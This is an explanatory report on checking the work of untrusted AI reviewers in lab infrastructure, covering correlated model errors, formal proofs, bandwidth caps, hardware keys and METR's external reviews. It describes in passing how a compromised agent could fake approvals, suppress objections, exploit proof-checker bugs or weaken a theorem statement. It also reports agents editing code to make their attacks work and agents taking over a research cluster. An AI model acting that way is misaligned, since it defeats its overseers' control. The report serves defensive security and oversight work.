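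Disagreements are still worth investigating, because one of the models may have found an honest mistake. If the models disagree about whether the rule lets an extra machine reach the weights, an engineer can test the connection. Agreement gives nobody a reason to investigate, and its value as evidence depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

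In the 1980s, researchers asked the same question about human programmers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

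Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Having students at two universities write the programs didn't prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, the shared faults all involved programs from both universities.

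Some students made the same mistakes on a difficult part of the task. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer because computers round numbers.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured a casual process with classroom programmers and too little testing, and that better-run projects had obtained different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the project their critics cited had tested independence. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs,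 whose team included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion they had. This is only their side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to attribute to careless students.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that if most versions fail in different ways, no wrong answer wins the vote, so the system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is surely right for an interceptor. A laboratory can wait when its reviewers disagree, but the distinction between a wrong answer and no answer still helps it little. A review ends in either approval or objection, so two reviewers who both miss the only flaw in a change will both approve it.

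Knight and Leveson studied one small program, and they claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

Wheeler argued convincingly that the experiment doesn't also undermine diverse double-compiling. People can easily make the same honest mistake, but two unrelated compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. The compilers also have to agree on only one input, the suspect compiler's source. Model reviewers are more like the students, because they read thousands of different changes and can share honest mistakes.

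A laboratory can't establish that two reviewers miss flaws independently just by testing for longer. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. To be 95% confident that two reviewers both miss fewer than one flaw in 100,000, a laboratory would need to give them the same set of about 300,000 flawed changes and find none that both missed.

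### Shared errors across companies

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with programs written by AI. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million further tests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 contest-style programming problems. They then calculated how much a majority vote would improve the results, and how much it would improve them if the failures were independent.

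Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions instead of code. They used answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard, HELM, and 349 on another, run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Study | Measurement | Result | If errors were unrelated |
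|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | Tests that two or more programs failed, out of a million | 429 | About 115 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the ideal improvement that five programs achieved by voting | 44% | 100% |
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42% | 13% |

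The AI programs in the missile experiment mostly shared one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different tool helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

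Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, single programs failed about 173 times on average, so voting improved much less on a typical program. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, and any one of them would have done better than nearly a third of the groups. Nobody could have known this before the tests, but it suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the number of models.

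Nogueira and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. Mixing models did help, since voting among programs from a single model brought less than 30% of the ideal improvement.

None of these studies tested models on reviewing code. As a rough guide, suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses were unrelated, adding the second reviewer would cut the share of flaws missed from 10% to 1%. If a second reviewer from another company achieved only 44% of that reduction, about 6% of flaws would still get past both.

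Most worryingly, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, the rate of shared wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when both models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Some of this similarity may come from the questions, since strong models probably err mostly where one wrong answer is especially plausible or the answer key is wrong. But security flaws can mislead models in the same way, for instance when a dangerous setting appears in many published examples.

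Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. This scored weaker models too highly, because wrong answers counted as correct when the marking model had made the same mistake. A reviewing model from another company could likewise approve a bad network rule if it would have written the same rule.

### The proposal in "Beyond Trusting Trust"

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes using several models to guard against a compromised one. Each model writes its own solution to the same programming task. The other models then measure how surprising they find it, and the least surprising solution wins. For a solution of n tokens, the score is:

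score = average over the other models of −(1/n) × Σ log P(each token, given the tokens before it)

If one compromised model adds malicious code, the others should assign that code a low probability and give the solution a worse score, even if none of them recognises the attack. However, McDanel's *Beyond Trusting Trust* is a perspective piece and reports no experiment.

McDanel states two assumptions. The models must come from diverse enough origins that they don't all share the same hidden weakness, and the malicious part must be fairly large compared with the whole solution. The second assumption is a serious problem for infrastructure code, where one line can open a path to the weights. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens with an average surprise of 0.5. If an attacker replaces 10 of them with tokens with a surprise of 6, the average rises only to 0.555. A harmless program with unusual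 variable names could easily have a higher average.

The method also gives ordinary code a good score, even when that code is unsafe. All 16 models in the Ansible study described earlier produced insecure settings when they had no security guidance. An insecure setting will score well if it is typical of the code that several models produce. McDanel's proposal may therefore work best against large, unusual additions by one compromised model, and it offers little protection against unintentional errors that the models share.

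### Different models also find different bugs

Security teams have practical reasons to use more than one model. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company searched 128 code repositories for flaws. Cloudflare reports that different models, given the same code, "each turn up a different share of the bugs". It uses one model to look for flaws and a different kind of model to judge the findings.

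A second model can find bugs that the first misses, even with the evidence that models share errors. Suppose that code contains 100 bugs and each of two models finds 60. If 45 of these are the same, the second model adds 15, bringing the total to 75. Both models miss the remaining 25, compared with about 16 if their misses were unrelated.

Cloudflare gives no figures for how much its models' findings overlap. It reports that a single run of its first tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. Since running the same model again can also reveal new bugs, a fair test of adding a second model would compare, for example, four runs of one model with two runs each of two models.

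Besides the second model's review, Cloudflare requires every confirmed flaw to come with a test that demonstrates it on the original code, because agents had sometimes edited the code to make their own attacks work. An ordinary program also checks that the files an agent refers to exist. These checks make reported flaws much easier to trust, but they can't reveal a flaw that neither model reported. Cloudflare makes no claim about how many flaws it misses, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code.

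### How independent a second model can be

Companies train their models on much of the same public text and code, which probably explains some of the shared errors. This overlap also gives an attacker a way to reach several models at once. In the experiments described earlier, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker put such documents on public websites, more than one company might collect them.

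Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can make two models less independent. Wheeler recommends using a second compiler that was never compiled by the suspect one, because the suspect could have planted something in it. Similarly, the second model should not have learned from text that the first wrote. This is difficult to guarantee when so much public code comes from AI and outsiders often can't tell how a model was trained. Kim and colleagues found one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

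An older or smaller model might be more independent, but it would also miss more. If the first reviewer misses 10% of flaws and a weaker second one misses half, 5% get past both even when their misses are unrelated. Wheeler's test avoids this problem because even a weak compiler can do its job perfectly, but a weak reviewer cannot recognise a flaw that is too subtle for it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a laboratory may have to choose between a strong second model that makes similar mistakes and a weaker one whose mistakes are more varied. The laboratory can compare the candidates by testing each on flaws that its own model has missed.

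Confidentiality is another obstacle. Wheeler points out that a company could show its compiler's source to one trusted organisation, which would run the test and publish only the files' fingerprints. A model has to read the code it reviews, but few laboratories would want to send a rival their firewall rules and sandbox code, which would help anyone trying to steal the weights. A rival would be equally reluctant to hand over the weights of its best model so that the laboratory could run it privately.

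The practical compromise is to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, on the laboratory's own machines, so that the code stays inside the company. The laboratory could limit the second model's reviews to changes that affect network rules, permissions or sandboxes. It could let that model, like its own, object to a change but never approve one alone.

Running the second model inside the laboratory can make the trust circular again. If the laboratory's own agents administer the second model's machine, a compromised agent could alter the code that the model reads or suppress its objections. The machine therefore needs separate administrators, and it should fetch each proposed change directly from the shared repository instead of accepting a copy or summary from the model that wrote it.

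## Proofs checked by small programs

When a second model approves a network rule, people still have to decide how far to trust it. A formal proof requires less trust, because it sets out every logical step in a language that a simple program can check. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a laboratory can accept a proof from a model it has no reason to trust.

### Hard to find, easy to check

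It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, finding a proof can take years, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calls writing proofs one of the best uses for AI models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce and they will have to try again.

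Checking a proof can take people far less effort than writing it. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely alone for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. To accept the theorem, people only have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is Fermat's, without reading the proof. That statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People therefore rely on the checker and the statement rather than on the model. Most security claims are longer or less familiar than Fermat's, so their statements are harder to confirm.

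### An access rule with a proof

Suppose a laboratory wants to be sure that no outside account can read the store that holds its weights. Accounts belong to groups, groups can belong to other groups, and some groups have permission to read the store. An account can read it if a chain of memberships leads from the account to one of those groups.

To prove that no such chain starts at an outside account, a model can supply a set S of accounts and groups. The checker then confirms three conditions.

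1. Every outside account is in S.
2. If anything in S belongs to a group, that group is also in S.
3. Nothing in S has permission to read the store.

Every chain from an outside account starts in S by condition 1 and stays there by condition 2, so by condition 3 it never reaches permission to read.

For example, suppose contractors belong to a guest group, which belongs to a support group. If those are the only outside accounts and memberships, S contains the contractors, the guests and the support group. If someone then adds the support group to the backup operators, who can read the store, S no longer meets condition 2, and adding the backup operators to S would violate condition 3. No other set works either, because the claim is now false. A model could not supply a valid S for this change, even if it wrote a persuasive explanation for approving it.

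An ordinary program could find S in this case by following the memberships. A model becomes useful when the rules are more complicated. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer such questions for every system in which accounts can create other accounts and pass on permissions. A model can still look for a suitable S in a particular system, describe it with a formula, and prove that S meets the conditions.

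| Part of the claim | What it contains here |
|---|---|
| Stated | No chain of memberships leads from an outside account to permission to read the store |
| Proved | S meets the three conditions, given the memberships and permissions in the policy file |
| Assumed | The file matches the live system, the list of outside accounts is complete, the access software obeys the file, no other copy of the weights exists, and the checker works |

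This proof would not have helped in the opening case, because the statement it proves covers only accounts. Someone has to think of including machines in the statement too.

### Compilers and an operating system core

One assumption in the table is that the access software obeys the file. Researchers have proved claims of this kind about a few important programs.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with random programs. They found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but found none in the proved parts after about six processor-years of testing.

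CompCert does not fully solve Thompson's problem, because an ordinary compiler still has to turn its source into an executable. De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that if that executable is compromised, all of CompCert's guarantees are void.

CakeML is a compiler for a language in the ML family. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs, so that every step of the compilation was a logical inference. This produced a file of machine code and a theorem that the file implements the compiler. No ordinary compiler had a chance to insert anything into that file. People must still trust HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and a little code that connects programs to the operating system. An ordinary compiler produced the HOL4 executable, so an attacker could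 try to make HOL4 accept a false theorem, though that would be much harder than making a compiler recognise a login program. CakeML also can't compile C, so a laboratory couldn't use it for a firewall written in C.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can reach, which makes it a natural foundation for a sandbox. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification, and later that it enforces access rights. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the cost at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that some startup and low-level code is correct. It also can't make up for a bad configuration, because seL4 will faithfully enforce permissions that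 are too broad.

Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that both CompCert and seL4 have had bugs. Keles recommends naming the properties proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified."

### A number that identifies a program

De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira propose a different way to show that an executable contains nothing extra. They borrow a numbering system that the logician Kurt Gödel used in 1931. Each position in a program gets a prime number, and each symbol gets an exponent. In their example, the symbols a, + and b have the exponents 4, 3 and 7, so "a + b" becomes 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷, or 33,750,000. Every whole number greater than 1 has only one set of prime factors, so anyone can recover the expression from this number.

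Their compiler, Charon, calculates one such number from the source and another from the low-level code it produces. If the two match, the low-level code contains exactly the same statements as the source, in the same order. Hidden instructions would add factors and change the number. The numbers grow exponentially with the length of the program, but Charon can store each one as a list of multiplications that grows only linearly.

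The rules for calculating the numbers are simple, so a second team could write its own program to apply them, and a person could check a short case by hand. But the method is far from ready for a laboratory's firewall. Charon handles a subset of C that excludes pointer arithmetic, which a lot of systems code uses. Keeping statements in order probably also rules out much of the reordering that ordinary compilers do to make programs faster. People must still trust the programs that calculate the numbers and the compilers that build those programs.

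### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Until recently, cost was the main reason most software went unproved. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in software proofs. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing software with huge numbers of generated inputs.

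The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. They show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

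Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need about 90 working years to read them. Rocq checked them instead, so the result doesn't depend on whether Claude was careful or honest. The statements to be proved came from existing fuzz tests, so Claude didn't choose what counted as success. Of all published work on AI and security, this comes closest to using an untrusted model without circular trust.

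OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the verification work also led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. However, a fix that removes a crash can break something else, and a proof that the software doesn't crash would not reveal that. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for software that needed no code changes, so outsiders can run the checker on them.

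A few weeks is far less than seL4's 20 person-years, but the two projects proved different things. seL4's proof covers what the system should do, while most of Claude's proofs cover only a few things a program must never do. A firewall could be proved never to crash and still let every machine connect to the weights. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely cause failures that automatic tests detect.

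Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, meets the published standard. It then wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. That proof couldn't show that the description matches the Python people actually use, so the interpreter also had to be compared with the standard one. The two agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and all the differences were known edge cases.

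The library proofs depend on a similar description of the computer, in which a program has one thread and a fixed amount of memory and runs on Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover problems with multiple threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, or faulty hardware. Most servers also don't use RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a far more common type of processor.

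In both projects, people don't have to trust the compiler because the proofs are about the executable itself. If Thompson's compiler had added a secret password to a login program, nobody could have proved that the executable accepted only users' real passwords. People do have to trust the description of the processor and operating system instead. SampCert, which Amazon uses to add random noise to private data, makes a different compromise. Its trusted base includes a purpose-built program that extracts code from the proof, but not the Lean compiler, according to Lean (2026), which maintains the proof language.

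### Proving which model answered

A laboratory may also want evidence that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype for producing such evidence. The company first commits to a model by publishing a value that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer, it supplies a zkSNARK, a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the answer. The person checking the proof doesn't need to see the weights.

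*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve can produce proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. At that speed, proving a review that processed a million tokens would take about two and a half hours. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. If that applied to the whole price of a $15 to $25 code review, the review would cost about $1,000 to $2,400. Running the model again to check a repeatable answer costs much less, but whoever does it needs the model's weights.

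Anthropic lists internal security among the possible uses. An outside investigator could confirm that the model named in a record had approved a network rule, without trusting the laboratory or having a copy of the model's weights. But if an attacker had poisoned the model before the company committed to it, the proof would still be valid, because the poisoned model did produce the answer. Like a replayed answer, the proof also would not show whether the rule was safe.

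### Who writes the statement

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the harder part. They discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into a formal language, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show the rest of the code is correct. As with network invariants, a model that also writes the specification can repeat its misunderstanding in it, and the checker will accept the result.

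Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks that people often confuse. In one, the formal statement is already settled and the AI only has to find a proof that the checker accepts. In the other, the AI also translates the statement from ordinary language, and it can change the meaning so that the checker accepts the proof. They show that no program can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language. They also argue that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the written argument. The Lean theorem can still hold, but checking it doesn't support the written proof.

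"Outsiders must not be able to read the weights" is ordinary language, so it must be translated into a formal statement before a program can check a proof of it. A laboratory can safely let a model write the proof, but a person needs to read and approve the formal statement. Models may write good drafts of that statement. ScienceToStartup summarises a May 2026 study in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, though the benchmark's stricter scoring accepted 81.3%. Some of that gap may come from ambiguous problems. A laboratory writing a new access rule would have no reference answer, so it could not easily tell an acceptable alternative from a mistake.

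A model could also weaken a correct statement later. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* notes that nobody can repair a broken proof by changing the theorem, whereas most changes to ordinary software also change what it is supposed to do. This protects a laboratory only if the model can't edit the theorem. Otherwise, a model whose proof fails could change "no outside account can read the weights" to "no active outside account can read the weights", and the new version would pass even if a dormant account could read them. It might also add an assumption that can never be true, which would make any conclusion provable.

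The approved statement, like the tests of network invariants, belongs in a file that the model has no permission to change. An engineer can also test the statement by breaking the rule in a copy of the system, for example by giving an outside account permission to read the store. If the model can still produce a proof that the checker accepts, something is wrong with the statement, its assumptions or the checker.

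### Bugs in the checker

Some widely used proof checkers are less reliable than Kleppmann suggests. He describes the checker as a small program that is itself verified, which makes it virtually impossible to sneak a bad proof past it. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, now called Rocq. One old bug made Coq confuse different cases of a data type that had more than 256 of them. A single bug of this kind can let someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

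Mathematicians rarely hit such bugs by accident, but a model may be more likely to, because it can make millions of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts. If the access rule is unsafe and the statement correctly expresses safety, no valid proof exists, so an attempt can succeed only by exploiting a bug. Keles writes that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs. They increasingly use a tool called comparator, which confirms that a proof establishes the agreed statement and uses only permitted assumptions.

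Running several independent proof checkers is a good defence, and it works better than asking several models to review code. A completed proof is either valid under the rules or not, so two correct checkers should agree on every proof they can finish checking. Any disagreement is therefore worth investigating, whereas honest code reviewers routinely disagree. Separate teams can still make the same mistake, as the students did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But a checker has a short, exact specification, and an attacker would have to get every checker to accept the same false proof.

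Somebody also has to maintain and run the checkers. If the laboratory's model fixes their bugs, compiles them and reports their results, the trust is circular again, however small the checkers are. A compromised compiler could make a checker accept any proof that contained a certain phrase. The laboratory could reduce this risk by building one checker up from a small initial program and running it on a machine that its agents can't reach. It could also use Candle, a checker that its developers proved correct down to the machine code using CakeML. Even then, people need a reason from outside the checker's logic to trust its rules, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

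### Judgements without a formal statement

Some questions have no precise statement to prove. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there is no formula.

Much of the work in the opening case is hard to check with a proof. Whether the backup job needed the access depended on what the engineer wanted and what alternatives existed. The large download could have been a routine backup or a theft, depending on who had asked for it and why. A laboratory could define "suspicious" and prove that its software applied the definition correctly, but people would still have to judge whether the definition was good. An attacker who knew the definition could also act in ways it didn't cover.

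A laboratory can, however, prove things about the procedure around the judgement. It could prove that its alert software never closes an alert about the weights store without a person's approval, and never deletes an alert before a person has seen it. The model then could not dismiss the alert alone, even if it misjudged the download completely.

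## People, outside reviewers and physical limits

Proving that alert software waits for a person's approval does little good if a model can give that approval. Laboratories can prevent this by requiring a person to touch a physical device to approve. They can also cap how fast data leaves a cluster, whatever the stated reason for sending it. Outside reviewers can check that these limits exist and work if the laboratory lets them see enough.

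### A speed limit on stolen weights

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic groups the security of its model weights with sandboxes, pull-request reviews and blocking classifiers as measures that can stop an action before it happens. Much of the weight security works without the model judgement that the reviews and classifiers depend on. Anthropic's published controls include caps on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval and hardware keys.

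Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry each second. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, so a slow connection makes them slow to steal. Suppose they take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 megabits a second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18.5 days

At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the same transfer would take 27 minutes. The cap gives people time to notice an attacker, though it doesn't keep one out. If someone checks the traffic once a day and has a 20% chance of spotting the theft each time, 18 checks give a 98% chance of catching it before it finishes. (All these figures are invented.) The real chance would be lower if the same person checked every day and had already decided the traffic was a backup.

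The cap has to apply to total outgoing traffic, because ten connections at 10 megabits a second each would cut the 18.5 days to less than two. The cap also protects only large files, since a one-megabyte file of passwords would take less than a second to send. It wouldn't stop a model from misusing the cluster from inside, because the model wouldn't need to send the weights anywhere.

The cap on outgoing data can't be lower than what serving customers requires. A cluster that sends customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second for the text alone. At that speed, copying the weights out would take less than six days. A laboratory can set a much lower cap on a research cluster that serves no customers, which is useful because its newest models are usually there.

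In the opening case, the cap would help only if the extra machine were behind it. If the machine had its own fast connection to the internet, the new rule would have opened a way around the cap without anyone needing to change it.

### Two people and a button

With two-person approval, the software grants a person's request for access to the weights only after a different person agrees. One stolen account or one dishonest employee is then not enough to gain access. If an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each account, and the two takeovers are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.04%. But if both people let the same AI agent act through their accounts, anyone who compromised the agent could make the request and approve it. The attacker's chance of gaining access would then be close to the chance of compromising the agent.

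A hardware key, a small device containing a secret number that never leaves it, makes it harder for an AI agent to fake an engineer's approval. When an engineer approves something, the server sends a fresh random value, the engineer touches the device, and the device signs the value with its secret. The server can check the signature without knowing the secret. An agent that controls the engineer's laptop can request a signature, but it can't supply the physical touch needed to produce one.

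Touching the key shows that somebody was there, not that they understood what they were approving. An engineer who touches it once in the morning may leave open a session that an agent can use all day. A laboratory should therefore require a new touch for each request to access the weights. It should also show the request on a separate screen that the agent can't control, because otherwise the agent could display a harmless request while submitting another. People can still approve requests out of habit, as research on automation bias suggests. If both approvers read only the model's explanation of why the backup needs access, a plausible explanation could persuade them both.

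### Who can loosen the limit

None of these limits has to interpret a model's explanation, but a person or program with the right permissions can change all of them.

| Limit | Who could loosen it | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap | Anyone who administers the network equipment | A slow physical link that someone must visit to replace |
| Two-person approval | Anyone who edits the list of approvers or the approval software | Two-person approval for changes to the list and software too |
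| Hardware key | Anyone who can register a new key or reset a lost one | Registration in person, by staff whose accounts agents can't use |

The agents that took over a research cluster at OpenAI could probably have raised a bandwidth cap set in that cluster's own software, but they could not have made a slow cable faster. A physical limit is useful mainly because someone has to go to the hardware to change it, and that person may ask why the change is needed.

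Emergencies are the usual weak point in access controls. If an engineer loses a key at midnight while a service is down, somebody will want a way in without it. A laboratory can keep a spare key in a safe and alert several people when anyone uses it. But if a model runs the help desk that resets keys, the laboratory's security again depends on trusting that model.

### What METR could check

People outside the company can't see whether any of this is in place. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with different access each time.

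| Review | Subject | What METR worked from | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Agreed that risk was very low |
| Early 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Report and some non-public material | Evidence did not adequately support the conclusion |
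| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Internal report only | Agreed that risk was low, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first in a series of reviews. In the next, METR (2026) worried that Claude Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That public record was useful because it didn't come from Anthropic's own tests. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*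 (2026) rejected the report's argument as inadequate.

The reviews from October and November 2026 make the best comparison because they cover different sections of the same report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the review questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

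Reviewers who have only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether that evidence is accurate or complete. If a report stated that only approved machines could reach the weights, reviewers could ask how the company knew, but they couldn't try to connect from another machine.

A company's right to veto reviews also affects how the public should read the published ones. If half of all reviews were critical and a company blocked 80% of those, only one in six published reviews would be critical. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, and METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it hasn't, but readers can't tell how many reviews a company has blocked.

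METR had much more access for the November review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

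This access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

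The public still can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

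Anthropic removed far more from the November assessment than from the October review, which it could have blocked entirely. This is probably because the November assessment drew on far more secret material. Readers of the November findings have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than having only Anthropic's, since METR saw the evidence and had less reason to reach a reassuring conclusion.

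However, METR used this access to study the pace of research, not to examine whether the bandwidth caps worked or who could change the network rules. The study was incomplete even on its own subject, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR has come closest to testing the infrastructure in its exercise on Anthropic's monitors. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says a researcher spent weeks working inside the company for that exercise.

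### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. METR (2026) says the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

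METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI tools at work. A survey can reveal habits that a company's written rules don't mention, such as engineers approving an agent's commands without reading them, though people may not admit to this.

Reviewing four companies in the same period can cover models that pre-release reviews would miss or reach late. A laboratory's newest model may be writing infrastructure code months before customers can use it, and some models never go on sale. METR favours regular assessments of whole companies for similar reasons. However, its report concentrated on agents that cause harm intentionally, so it was not designed to find a network rule that a model had approved by mistake.

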